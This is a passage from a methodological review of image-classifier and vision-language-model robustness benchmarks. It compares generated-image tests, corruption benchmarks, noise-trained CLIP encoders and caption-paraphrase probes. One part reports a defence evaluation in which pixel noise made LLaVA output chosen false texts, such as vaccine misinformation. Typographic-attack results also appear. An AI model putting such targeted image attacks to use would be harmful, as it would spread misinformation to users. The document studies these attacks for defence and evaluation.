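Some words recurred in the most successful sentences. "Green" filled the colour slot 61.0 per cent of the time, "stretching" the gesture slot 53.3 per cent and "foggy" the weather slot 46.3 per cent. These counts do not prove that each word causes errors, because a word can become common in a genetic search just by sharing a sentence with a more harmful one. The researchers therefore put the frequent words into 12 new prompts. ResNet-101 misclassified 72.9 per cent of the 48 pictures these produced, compared with 29.3 per cent for random words. This confirms that the words are harmful as a group but doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. To measure the effect of fog, for example, a tester would need the same sentences with "sunny" in place of "foggy".

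They also searched Google for photographs matching phrases such as "A cat is stretching". ResNet-101 got 42 per cent of 50 such photographs wrong, compared with 14 per cent of 50 photographs found with random words. The gap of 28 points is uncertain by about 17 points either way because the samples are small, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. This is the best evidence in the study that the search found something about real scenes as well as about Midjourney. The 14 per cent error rate is at most about half the rate on generated pictures with random words. Real photographs of unusual scenes may be easier than generated ones, or Google may have returned photographs that matched the words only loosely.

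The descriptions found with Midjourney also led to errors with other image generators, at rates from 63 per cent with DALL·E 3 to 90 per cent with a version of Stable Diffusion. The researchers give no error rates for random words with these generators, so it is unclear how many of these errors are due to the search.

The pictures themselves transferred even better. Those made to mislead a ResNet also misled eleven other classifiers 86 to 92 per cent of the time, including two trained to resist worst-case pixel noise. All these classifiers may share a weakness, or some of the pictures may not clearly show the animal, which would make any classifier fail.

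A picture of a green dog in clothes is only partly natural variation. Fog, stretching and a second animal are common in photographs, and people do dress their dogs. But green dogs are rare outside cartoons unless their fur is dyed, and hardly any user will ever take a picture that combines green fur, glasses and fog. People would probably still recognise the dog, so such pictures can reveal real weaknesses in a model, but not how common those weaknesses are.

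### The same gap in CLIP

Zhu and colleagues attacked classifiers that take no text, so their error rates do not apply directly to VLMs. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on CLIP. They gave Stable Diffusion short prompts, such as "A backpack in the wheat field", to make pictures of 113 kinds of object, each with one of 468 backgrounds, 47 textures or 32 materials. On the full pool of pictures, a large CLIP model was right 94 to 96 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent on ImageNet photographs.

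The researchers then kept only the pictures that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all got wrong. After people had checked the labels, 4,835 pictures remained. CLIP ViT-B/16, which was not used in the selection, scored 21.9 per cent on them.

The difference between roughly 94 and 22 per cent comes mostly from selection, although the two scores belong to different CLIP models. A paper that reported only the second figure would suggest that CLIP cannot recognise a backpack in a wheat field, when it usually can. CLIP's error rate of about 5 per cent on the full pool is far below the 36.5 per cent that random words caused in ResNet-101. The models differ, but CLIP's task was also easier, because each prompt changed one property of the object or scene rather than the seven that Zhu and colleagues changed.

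Models that answer questions about images did better on the selected pictures, partly because their task was easier. Zhang and colleagues asked them to choose between two categories, the correct one and the incorrect one to which CLIP gave the highest probability. MiniGPT-4, an early model of this type, scored 72.0 per cent, while random guessing would score 50 per cent.

### Position, size, orientation and context

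*Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies simpler properties. Its benchmark, V2R-Bench, has 428,000 images and tests 21 answering models. In the two basic tasks, a model names an object, such as a cat or a car, or says which of eight directions an arrow points. Image-processing software and an image generator place the object at different points in the picture, rotate it, shrink it to as little as a twentieth of the background's size, and set it against a plain colour or a realistic scene.

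The main measure of robustness, performance consistency, is 1 minus the standard deviation of accuracy across the variations:

C = 1 − √( (1/N) Σ (M_v − M̄)² )

Here M_v is the accuracy under variation v, N is the number of variations and M̄ is the average accuracy. Fan and colleagues combine C with a measure of how similar a model's answers are to one another in meaning and wording, and with a language model's ratings of the answers. The table gives results, in percentages, for four of the models when the position varies.

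| Model | Object accuracy | Object robustness | Direction accuracy | Direction robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 98.3 | 78.2 | 96.2 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 26.0 | 91.1 | 62.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 5.9 | 94.5 | 40.2 | 91.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | 1.7 | 96.8 | 19.0 | 93.7 |

LLaVA-1.6 almost never names the object correctly, yet its robustness score, C, is nearly as high as GPT-4o's, because the formula guarantees a high score when accuracy is very low. If average accuracy is 2 per cent, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(0.02 × 0.98), or 0.14, so C cannot fall below 0.86. Like other measures of consistency, C is of little use unless accuracy is reported with it.

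The accuracy figures also need some caution. For 13 of the 21 models, accuracy under changes of orientation is identical to accuracy under changes of context, to the decimal and on both tasks. Separate measurements would rarely agree this exactly, so one of the two sets may be a copying error. There is also no human score to show how many of the smallest objects a person could name.

Seven models did slightly better when the object was away from the centre of the picture. Llama 3.2 11B, for example, gave the arrow's direction correctly 35.9 per cent of the time when the arrow was in the outer part and 27.2 per cent when it was in the middle. LLaVA's accuracy fell as the object shrank and levelled out once it covered about a hundredth of the picture.

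### Architecture or habit

Fan and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the small network that converts image features into vectors for the language model. They trained a simple classifier on the features before and after this step (linear probing) to measure how much information about the object remained. In LLaVA-1.5, the classifier's accuracy fell from 44.2 to 3.2 per cent for objects and from 82.6 to 11.7 per cent for directions. They conclude that the weakness is architectural and that joining separately trained parts lets errors build up.

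The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. In Qwen2-VL, the probe's accuracy for objects rose from 44.6 to 65.9 per cent after the conversion, and its accuracy for directions stayed at 100 per cent. But the model still named the object correctly in only 6 to 18 per cent of cases, so its failures must have another cause. The researchers also found that training on more varied pictures helped little. They take this as evidence against a shortage of data as the cause, but suggest that they may not have used enough varied pictures.

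The 2026 study by Wang, Wu and colleagues points to reliance on prior knowledge as a different cause of at least some errors. They edited pictures so that the right answer is unusual. For example, when asked to count the legs of a peacock with three visible legs, models often answer "2". This is a good test of sensitivity because a model that relies on what it knows about birds will get it wrong, although a three-legged peacock isn't ordinary variation. The benchmark also covers colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction objects face and their relative positions.

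Adding 16 solved examples to the prompt, without retraining, raised the largest Qwen3-VL model's score by 27.2 points on the edited pictures and only 2.9 on pictures where the usual answer was right. On both kinds of picture combined, five models of around 30 billion parameters, from different families, scored between 44.1 and 75.2 per cent without examples and between 64.7 and 86.6 per cent with them.

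If examples alone can correct an answer, the model could already extract the necessary information from the picture, so a fixed flaw in the architecture cannot explain the error. Such a flaw might explain other errors, since the examples helped less in small models and left many answers wrong. The models given examples are also newer than those in V2R-Bench, and the tasks only partly overlap.

### Corruption as a separate question

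*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) extends the older image-corruption tests to models that answer questions about pictures. It uses 42 kinds of corruption at three strengths and 7 on-or-off changes, such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 settings. It applies each setting to 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with ten options. The first version of the paper covered 11 open models. The conference version covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same main findings.

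How bad a distorted image looked was a poor predictor of how much it lowered a model's accuracy. The mildest setting of glass blur, which imitates a view through textured glass, lowered MMBench accuracy by an average of 8.1 points across nine models. Heavy JPEG compression lowered the accuracy of the Qwen3-VL models by only 0.3 points. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from enlarging the image to six times its size by interpolation. Saxena and colleagues suggest that such changes disturb the small patches that image encoders divide an image into, while changes in brightness or compression leave the local structure intact.

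Within a single kind of corruption, strength predicts the loss of accuracy better. On MMBench, the loss failed to grow steadily across the three strengths, from low to high, in 30 per cent of cases, compared with the 83 per cent (five in six) expected if strength had no effect. On MMMU-Pro, it failed to do so in 56 per cent of cases, but most mild corruptions there changed accuracy by a point or less. One point is about five questions, so chance could easily reverse the order.

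Glass blur was unusual in doing less harm at higher settings. For the Qwen3-VL models, the loss fell from 7.0 to 5.6 and then 4.1 points. Saxena and colleagues list the width of the blur as its setting, and a wider blur might smooth over the displaced pixels. If so, the "low" setting may not be the mildest.

Some of the on-or-off changes also alter the correct answer. Mirroring pictures from left to right lowered scores by 6.9 points on MMBench, which includes questions about where things are. If the smaller of two dogs stands on the left, mirroring the picture changes the correct answer to "right", but the answer key still has "left", so a model that answers correctly loses a point. Blur and compression do not have this problem unless they destroy the detail that the question is about.

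*VLM-RobustBench* tests models on many kinds of image damage that phones, websites and image-processing software can cause, and also measures each model's accuracy without the picture. Removing the picture lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so image damage has much less room to lower accuracy on MMMU-Pro. Nearly all of the benchmark's settings damage the picture without changing the scene, so it does not test semantic variation. A model could answer accurately on damaged pictures and still fail on unfamiliar scenes, or the reverse, so a single robustness score that averages the two would be hard to interpret.

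### Errors that come from the pictures

A low score on generated pictures can result from flaws in the pictures or from a model that generalises poorly. *How good are deep models in understanding the generated images?* (2022) tested models on pictures from DALL·E 2 and Midjourney and could not determine which explained the low scores. Generators have since improved, but the problem remains.

Generated pictures can be harder or easier for models than photographs. In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026), models had lower agreement scores on 50 synthetic street scenes than on 50 photographs, although their ranking stayed the same. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a classifier trained on pictures from the generator Flux-dev scored 95.5 per cent on new pictures from the same generator but 19.3 per cent on real ones.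 The generator evidently produces narrow, easily separated versions of each category, so a test made of such pictures could overstate a model's accuracy. This may partly explain why CLIP did better on the *ImageNet-D* pool than on ImageNet.

The safest remedy is to use the same generator for both sides of a comparison. Wang, Wu and colleagues generated or regenerated their ordinary pictures with Gemini, as they did their edited ones, so a difference in results between the two cannot simply reflect the generator's style. Another option is to compare the results with those for real pictures of the same content. *MM-SCALE* (2026), a benchmark of moral judgement, did so with photographs that matched its captions. It also inspected its generated pictures for faults and found minor distortions in 9 per cent and severe ones in 2 per cent.

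Wrong labels are a second source of error. A generator may ignore part of a description, and an editor may change more than the tester asked for. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic check for edited pictures. Software marks the region the edit should affect, aligns the new picture with the original, and measures the share of pixels that changed inside and outside that region. An edit passes if enough pixels change inside the region and few change outside it. The check detects a shifted background, but it does not detect errors in what the picture shows, such as a third leg that looks like a shadow.

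People have to look at the picture to find that kind of fault. In the Princeton study by Wang, Wu and colleagues, two annotators labelled each picture without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept it only if both gave that answer. The check for *ImageNet-D* was looser, because workers could accept an object they did not recognise as the named category if it could serve the same purpose. Their agreement was 91 per cent. When models score around 20 per cent, a few doubtful labels hardly change the overall finding, but they could change the ranking of models with similar scores.

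Zhu and colleagues used CLIP to keep the animal visible during the search. Ten volunteers rated how strongly the intended animal showed in 100 pictures, 50 from a search with the CLIP term and 50 from a search without it. The average rating was 8.1 out of 10 with the term and 3.3 without it. Without the CLIP term, the search drifted towards pictures that barely showed the animal, and a classifier that fails to name the animal in those pictures is not really making an error. The error rate is based on the assumption that a person would name the animal correctly. The 8.1 rating is reassuring, but it does not show how often a person would do so.

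The size of this effect is surprising because the CLIP term, weighted by λ = 0.1, can add at most 0.1 to a sentence's fitness, while one more misclassified picture out of eight adds 0.125. The search will therefore usually favour a sentence that causes one more misclassification, even if it makes the animal harder to see.

Using CLIP as the judge also biases later tests of CLIP itself on the same pictures, as in an audit that compares 22 models on such images. The search favours pictures in which CLIP detects the animal, which gives CLIP and similar encoders an advantage. *ImageNet-D* has the reverse bias, since three of the four models used to select its pictures were versions of CLIP. A fair comparison between CLIP and other encoders needs pictures that were selected without using any of the models under test and whose labels people have confirmed.

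## One set of image encoders tested on three tasks

Most of the tests described so far cover one task, usually naming an object. An image encoder that does badly at naming an object might still supply enough information to outline it or answer a question about it. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, an April 2026 audit by Jia and colleagues, tested one set of models on all three tasks, using ImageNet-A, photographs with misleading words, and generated pictures of animals. SigLIP 2 was the most robust overall, and versions of CLIP with extra training against pixel noise often did worse than ordinary CLIP.

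### Models and pictures

The audit covers 22 models, which fall into seven families.

| Family | Models | Description |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 3 | The original dual encoders |
| ResNet CLIP | 1 | A CLIP model with a ResNet image encoder |
| FARE | 4 | CLIP with extra training against pixel noise |
| TeCoA | 2 | CLIP with an earlier form of the same training |
| SigLIP 2 | 4 | Dual encoders trained with a sigmoid loss |
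| PaliGemma 2 | 4 | Answering models that join a SigLIP image encoder to the language model Gemma 2 |
| BLIP-2 | 4 | Answering models that use the language model FLAN-T5 or OPT |

Jia and colleagues used ImageNet-A and RTA-100 unchanged, along with ImageNet pictures that had the name of a wrong category printed on them. To generate the pictures they call "language-induced", they repeated the genetic search of Zhu and colleagues but replaced Midjourney with Z-Image, an open image generator.

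The audit gives the size of the generated set as 160 pictures per animal in one place and 100 in another. It also doesn't name the classifier that the search was meant to mislead. If that classifier was CLIP, a low score for CLIP on these pictures would be partly a result of the selection.

### The three tasks

An image encoder can classify pictures using its own text encoder, but the other two tasks need an extra component. The audit attached different components to different encoder families.

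| Task | CLIP, FARE and TeCoA | SigLIP family | BLIP-2 | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | None | None | Not tested | Accuracy |
| Segmentation | CLIPSeg decoder | Small segmentation head | Small decoder | Foreground overlap, pixel accuracy |
| Question answering | CLIP-ViL | Gemma 2, as part of PaliGemma 2 | Its own language model | Accuracy, exact match |

In segmentation, the model marks the pixels that belong to a named object. Foreground overlap, or intersection over union, is the number of pixels in both the model's region and the true region, divided by the number in at least one of them. If each region has 100 pixels and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 33 per cent. Pixel accuracy, the share of all pixels that the model labels correctly, can be misleading for small objects. If the object covers 5 per cent of the picture, a model that marks nothing has a pixel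 accuracy of 95 per cent and an overlap of zero.

The ordinary test sets used for comparison are ImageNet for classification, PhraseCut (photographs with a phrase and an outlined region) for segmentation, and VQA v2 for question answering. Jia and colleagues made versions of PhraseCut and VQA v2 with misleading words printed on the pictures, and adapted ImageNet-A and the generated animals to segmentation and question answering. RTA-100 is used only for classification.

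### Results by task

The written results include only three numbers, all for classification, and charts show the rest. Jia and colleagues give CLIP's figure on the generated animals, 38.25 per cent, in brackets after writing that its performance "drops significantly", so a reader could take it for the size of the drop. However, they then write that the noise-trained CLIP models have "even lower accuracy" on ImageNet-A, at 34.17 per cent, and on RTA-100, at 31.6 per cent, which only makes sense if 38.25 per cent is also an accuracy.

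The 38.25 per cent can't be one model's score on 1,000 pictures, because that would mean 382.5 correct answers. It is either an average over several CLIP models or a score on all 1,600 pictures. The text gives no score for pictures of the same animals generated from plain prompts, like those Zhu and colleagues had, so we don't know how much the unusual scenes lowered the score.

The three figures are also less different than they look, because the sets have different numbers of categories. If the models chose only among each set's own categories, random guessing would score 10 per cent on the ten animals, 0.5 per cent on ImageNet-A and 1 per cent on RTA-100. A chance-corrected score puts guessing at 0 and a perfect result at 1:

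chance-corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

This gives almost equal results of 0.31 for CLIP on the generated animals, and 0.34 and 0.31 for the noise-trained models on ImageNet-A and RTA-100.

SigLIP 2 did better than both kinds of CLIP on nearly all the classification sets, and it also kept more of its accuracy in segmentation. Every model family segmented markedly worse on the generated animals and on pictures with printed words. Printed words affected BLIP-2 relatively little, but its segmentation was still poor, especially on ImageNet-A and the generated animals.

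In question answering, the SigLIP family was again the most stable. BLIP-2 models with FLAN-T5 were more robust than those with OPT, but the comparison isn't quite fair because one of the OPT models received a few solved examples with each question and the other BLIP-2 models received none. The audit also reports a slight advantage for FLAN-T5 in segmentation. This is hard to explain, since the segmentation decoder uses features from BLIP-2's image encoder and the language model has no obvious role.

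### Two ways to train against pixel noise

TeCoA and FARE are adversarial fine-tuning methods, which train an existing encoder further on images with worst-case pixel noise. An attacker who knows a model's weights can use such noise to make the model give a specific answer. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduces FARE and also describes TeCoA.

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the training allows each value to change by at most ε, usually 2/255 or 4/255 of the full range. For every training picture x, an algorithm searches within this limit for the altered picture z with the highest loss. It takes ten small steps, each changing the pixels in the direction that increases the loss. The training then adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the loss on z.

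TeCoA, which Mao and co-authors proposed in 2023, uses the ordinary classification loss. With f_k(z) as the cosine similarity between the altered picture and the text for category k, and y as the correct category, the loss is:

L_TeCoA = max over z of −log( exp(f_y(z)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(z)) )

The encoder therefore learns to give the right ImageNet category even under the worst allowed noise. Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses. The loss involves only the texts for ImageNet's categories, so training can distort how the encoder represents other things. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a vector, so training can change the lengths freely, which may cause errors in a language model that uses the full vectors.

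FARE uses no labels or texts. If φ(z) is the new encoder's vector for the altered picture and φ_orig(x) is the original CLIP's vector for the unaltered one, the loss is the squared distance between them:

L_FARE = max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖²

The new encoder should therefore produce for a noisy picture what the original CLIP would have produced for the clean one. If it does, it can replace CLIP inside an answering model such as LLaVA without retraining the language model. The fine-tuning takes two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2 per cent of the computation used to train CLIP.

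Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that a small change in the image vector can cause only a small change in its similarity to any text. If the vector moves by 5 per cent of its original length, no cosine similarity can change by more than 0.1. The guarantee is loose in practice, since CLIP's similarities for competing categories often differ by less than 0.1.

### What the training protects and what it costs

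The evidence that FARE achieves its intended purpose is strong. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six specific texts, such as false claims about vaccines, by adding noise to 25 pictures per text. At a noise strength of 2/255, the attack always worked with ordinary CLIP and never worked with any of the four noise-trained encoders. At 4/255, it still never worked against the two encoders trained at that strength, and it worked in 2 to 3 per cent of cases against the other two.

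The table shows percent accuracy for a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, and its noise-trained versions. The number after each name is the training strength, so FARE-2 was trained at 2/255. "Other sets" is the average over 13 classification datasets other than ImageNet, and "attacked" means with noise of 4/255.

| Encoder | ImageNet | Other sets | Other sets, attacked | VQA v2 with LLaVA | VQA v2 with LLaVA, attacked |
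|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 80.2 | 60.0 | 27.0 | 66.9 | 21.8 |
| FARE-2 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 20.5 | 71.7 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA-4 | 75.2 | 54.2 | 31.9 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| FARE-4 | 70.4 | 61.1 | 32.4 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

FARE loses less accuracy than TeCoA at the same strength, as its designers intended. But most of the loss doesn't show up on ImageNet. TeCoA-2 beats ordinary CLIP by 5 points on ImageNet but trails it by 13 on the other sets. Even FARE-2 is within a point of CLIP on ImageNet but loses 6 points on the other sets.

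Other research groups find the same trade-off. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), TeCoA lowered average accuracy on 15 other datasets from 62.5 to 53.6 per cent but raised accuracy under weak noise from 7.9 to 31.3 per cent.

Fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to explain the loss. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) includes a CLIP model that had ordinary fine-tuning and has almost no resistance to noise. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to the original's (84.9 against 85.1 per cent), while TeCoA's was 64.6 per cent and FARE's 74.4 per cent.

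### Noise-trained encoders on unusual photographs

Schlarmann and colleagues tested FARE on some natural variation. FARE-2 scored 85.5 per cent on artistic renderings of ImageNet's categories, compared with 87.9 per cent for ordinary CLIP. The two were level on sketches. They did not test FARE on ImageNet-A, where the losses are much larger.

Jia and colleagues describe the weakness of noise-trained CLIP on natural pictures as "previously unknown", but an earlier paper had already measured it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, tested the same types of encoder without any attack and obtained these accuracies, in percentages:

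| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.5 | 70.8 | 68.9 | 59.6 |
| TeCoA-2 | 80.1 | 32.5 | 47.6 | 58.4 |
| FARE-2 | 74.5 | 40.6 | 53.4 | 59.7 |
| TeCoA-4 | 74.9 | 19.8 | 39.6 | 54.2 |
| FARE-4 | 70.8 | 23.7 | 43.9 | 56.7 |

FARE-2 and CLIP differ by 1 point on ImageNet but by 30 points on ImageNet-A. The four noise-trained encoders average 29 per cent on ImageNet-A, close enough to the audit's 34.17 per cent to support reading the audit's figure as an accuracy. Two separate sets of measurements therefore support the finding that these encoders do worse than ordinary CLIP on unusual photographs.

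This doesn't contradict the evidence for FARE, because pixel noise and unusual scenes are different problems. FARE trains the encoder on pictures that differ from a photograph by a few steps of brightness per pixel. Moving a dog from a lawn to a staircase changes many pixels by far more, so the training doesn't cover the resulting picture. FARE also trains the new encoder to match the original only on ImageNet's training photographs, so the two can diverge on other kinds of picture. When their generated animal pictures misled classifiers trained with noise, Zhu and colleagues gave a similar explanation, that such training concentrates on noise and may not suit changes in content.

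These arguments explain why noise training might not help, but not why it does harm. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that brief fine-tuning makes the encoder overfit to ImageNet, whose pictures are less varied than CLIP's original training data. TeCoA-2's gain on ImageNet and losses elsewhere are consistent with this. The sketch results are harder to explain, because accuracy barely fell even though sketches look less like ImageNet photographs than the images in ImageNet-A do.

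Another possibility is that an encoder becomes resistant to noise partly by ignoring faint detail. This would matter little for a sketch, which has strong outlines, but more for a small or half-hidden animal in a cluttered photograph. Comparing noise-trained and ordinary encoders on the same objects at different sizes could test this, but none of these studies does so directly.

The size of the drop also depends on the starting point. OpenAI's CLIP is unusually good on ImageNet-A. An ordinary CLIP of the same size, trained on a different collection of web pictures called LAION-400M, scored 72.8 per cent on ImageNet but only 46.5 per cent on ImageNet-A, not far above FARE-2. Wang, Xie and colleagues' own model, which had noise training from the start on about a billion web pictures, scored 46.1 per cent on ImageNet-A. That model is larger and was trained on different data, so the comparison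 doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

Newer defences avoid much of the loss in accuracy on unaltered pictures by leaving the encoder's weights unchanged and correcting the image vector when the model is in use. In *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) remove the part of the image vector that has no counterpart in the category texts, then compare several crops of the picture with several descriptions of each category. On a smaller CLIP model, this raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0 to 22.7 per cent for attacked pictures and from 30.3 to 31.8 per cent for unaltered ones.

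*ReACT-CLIP* (August 2026) tests another defence of this kind and still uses TeCoA and FARE for comparison. On six image sets where TeCoA lowered ordinary accuracy by 9 to 29 points, the new defence lowered it by about 2 points at most. Therefore, only some defences against pixel noise lower accuracy on unusual photographs.

### Heatmaps, sparse features and attention heads

Jia and colleagues looked inside the encoders to find out why they fail. They propose that CLIP relies too much on text and other local details in images, and that unusual images disrupt the features it normally uses.

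**Heatmaps.** A transformer uses attention to combine information from different parts of a picture. The heatmap method weights the model's attention by how much it affects the score for a chosen category, then adds up the results across layers. For pictures with misleading words, CLIP's heatmaps were concentrated on the words. The noise-trained models' heatmaps were smoother but still highlighted the text, while those of SigLIP 2 and BLIP-2 highlighted it less. On ImageNet-A, only SigLIP 2's heatmaps stayed focused on the object.

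The audit gives examples and general descriptions but no count of how often each pattern occurred. A heatmap shows only where the model's attention went, and the model might have made the same mistake without the text. Covering the words and running the model again is a better test. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The model had to choose between the object and the word. CLIP ViT-L/14 was right 40.1 per cent of the time with the word visible and 99.1 per cent with it painted over, so the words clearly cause the errors.

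Jia and colleagues attribute CLIP's bias towards text to training on web pictures. But SigLIP also learned from web pictures, and its ViT-B/16 version scored 81.4 per cent in Westerhoff and colleagues' test with the words visible. The choice of web pictures seems to matter a great deal, since the accuracy of CLIP models with the ViT-B/16 design ranged from 68.4 to 91.8 per cent across ten training sets.

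**Sparse features.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents an encoder's internal values as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as fur or a wheel. Jia and colleagues plotted how often each feature was active, how strongly, and how widely its activity was spread across categories (label entropy). On ImageNet, most of the strong features were spread across many categories. On the difficult sets, many rarely active features with low label entropy appeared. They conclude that the difficult pictures shift the model away from its main features and towards specialised, less reliable ones.

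This conclusion is weakly supported because the sets have different numbers of categories. A feature equally active for every category has an entropy of log₂ K bits, where K is the number of categories, so the maximum is 10.0 bits for ImageNet's 1,000 categories, 7.6 for ImageNet-A's 200 and 3.3 for the ten animals. The difficult sets would therefore show lower entropy even if the encoder handled their pictures perfectly. Jia and colleagues don't mention correcting for this. Comparing the pictures CLIP got right with those it got wrong in the same set would avoid the problem.

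**Attention heads.** Each layer of the encoder has several attention heads, which combine information in parallel. Jia and colleagues switched off CLIP's heads one at a time and measured the change in accuracy. Switching off a head is an intervention, so it gives better evidence of a cause than a heatmap does. For pictures with misleading words, switching off any one of a few heads changed accuracy by more than 15 per cent. It is unclear from the chart's caption whether accuracy rose or fell. A rise would suggest that the head was passing on the misleading word, and a fall that CLIP needed the head to recognise the object.

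No consistent pattern appeared for ImageNet-A or the generated animals, and Jia and colleagues accept that removing individual heads would probably not help there. In their conclusion, they still credit head removal and another kind of adversarial training with improving robustness. The audit reports no experiment that used either as a remedy, and its discussion section only recommends them.

### The encoder or the component attached to it

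The comparison between ordinary and noise-trained CLIP is the best controlled part of the audit, because both are paired with the same type of component in each task. The component could still favour ordinary CLIP, because the audit doesn't make clear whether the decoder or answering network was trained separately for each encoder. If it was trained on ordinary CLIP's features, it might work badly with TeCoA's, because fine-tuning can change the lengths of the feature vectors.

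Comparisons between families are less reliable. In question answering, CLIP's features go to CLIP-ViL, which processes the question with an LSTM, an older and much smaller kind of language network, while SigLIP's features go to Gemma 2, the modern large language model in PaliGemma 2. If PaliGemma 2 does better on an unusual image, either the encoder or the language model could be responsible. PaliGemma 2 also uses the original SigLIP encoder, not SigLIP 2, so the audit does not show the same SigLIP 2 encoders leading in all three tasks.

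Westerhoff and colleagues tested four LLaVA models that all use the same CLIP image encoder, and their results show how much the language model can matter. With the misleading words visible, the models' accuracy ranged from 39.5 to 84.9 per cent, and the largest model did best. The encoder alone scored 33.9 per cent. GPT-4o, whose encoder is not public, scored 96.8 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 91.1 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both, but by 2025 the best answering models were already much harder to mislead in this way than CLIP.

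In a preliminary experiment, Westerhoff and colleagues also replaced LLaVA's image encoder with one that had done better in their test, keeping the language model and training the same. Robustness didn't clearly improve, and overall performance fell. So ranking encoders on their own doesn't reliably predict which answering model will be more robust.

SigLIP 2's lead in classification doesn't have this problem, since classification uses no extra component. The lead also agrees with the high ImageNet-A scores other researchers report for SigLIP 2. Its cause is still uncertain, because SigLIP 2 and OpenAI's CLIP differ in both training data and training loss. When Westerhoff and colleagues compared SigLIP and CLIP models trained on the same data, SigLIP scored only 7 points higher on misleading words (75.8 against 69.0 per cent).

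### Machine-made answers and fixed wording

ImageNet-A and the generated animal images came without outlines or questions, so Jia and colleagues used Grounded-Segment-Anything, an automatic segmentation tool, to draw the outlines and GPT-4o to write the questions and answers. They mention no human check of either. If the tool misses a dog's legs in the fog, a model that outlines the whole dog loses points. Such errors are probably most common on the most unusual pictures, where they would look like a lack of robustness in the models under test.

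People wrote the original VQA v2 questions, and GPT-4o's questions may differ from them in style, difficulty and length of answer. Networks of the CLIP-ViL type usually choose from a fixed list of common short answers, so they would fail whenever GPT-4o's answer was not on the list. A drop in accuracy between VQA v2 and the new sets could therefore come from the questions as well as the pictures. The version of VQA v2 with printed words is a cleaner test because it keeps the original questions and answers. A blind baseline on the GPT-4o questions would also help, since some of them may be answerable without the picture.

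CLIP's low score on the generated animals shows a weakness in recognising unusual scenes. Jia and colleagues interpret it as evidence that CLIP is vulnerable to "subtle linguistic variation", but their experiment can't show this because only the pictures changed. The search chose words such as "foggy" for the image generator, and CLIP then compared every picture with the same sentences, of the form "a photo of a dog". SigLIP models do poorly in a different test, which keeps the picture fixed and changes the sentence.

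## Reworded captions and search queries

SigLIP did poorly on Language-Guided Invariance Probing, a test Lee published in November 2025, but that result is probably a measurement error. The test changes only the caption, so any change in a dual encoder's score comes from the text. Other researchers reword search queries and compare the lists of pictures that a model returns. Dual encoders are robust to small changes in a caption's framing but less robust to paraphrases.

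### Captions with one word changed

Lee took 40,000 COCO photographs, each with five captions written by people, and used fixed rules to make two kinds of variant.

Many of the paraphrase rules only add a framing phrase, such as "a photo of" or "In this image". Others make an active sentence passive, replace an adjective or verb with a synonym, or move a phrase. The rules produced up to six paraphrases per caption, for a total of about 1.2 million pairs.

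Each altered caption changes one word that names an object, colour or number, using lists of 11 objects, 11 colours and 5 numbers. For example, "a brown dog laying on the ground" becomes "a brown person laying on the ground". Many of the original captions contain none of the listed words, so there are only 80,632 altered captions.

If s(I, c) is the cosine similarity between picture I and its original caption c, c′ is a paraphrase and c† is an altered caption, the three measures are:

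invariance error = average of |s(I, c) − s(I, c′)|

sensitivity gap = average of s(I, c) − s(I, c†)

positive rate = share of altered captions for which s(I, c) > s(I, c†)

Suppose a picture scores 0.30 with its caption, 0.29 with a paraphrase and 0.25 with an altered caption. The invariance error is 0.01, the gap between the true and altered captions is 0.05, and the true caption ranks first. Random scores would give a positive rate of 0.5.

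The table shows results for nine models. OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP, and EVA02-CLIP is a version with a stronger image encoder. The last column, the error divided by the gap, is not in Lee's paper.

| Model | Invariance error | Sensitivity gap | Positive rate | Error ÷ gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.866 | 0.33 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.873 | 0.33 |
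| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.898 | 0.17 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.908 | 0.20 |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.896 | 0.17 |
| SigLIP base, 224 pixels | 0.055 | −0.017 | 0.474 | – |
| SigLIP base, 384 pixels | 0.058 | −0.021 | 0.464 | – |
| SigLIP large, 384 pixels | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.538 | 6.5 |
| SigLIP 2 base, 224 pixels | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.649 | 5.1 |

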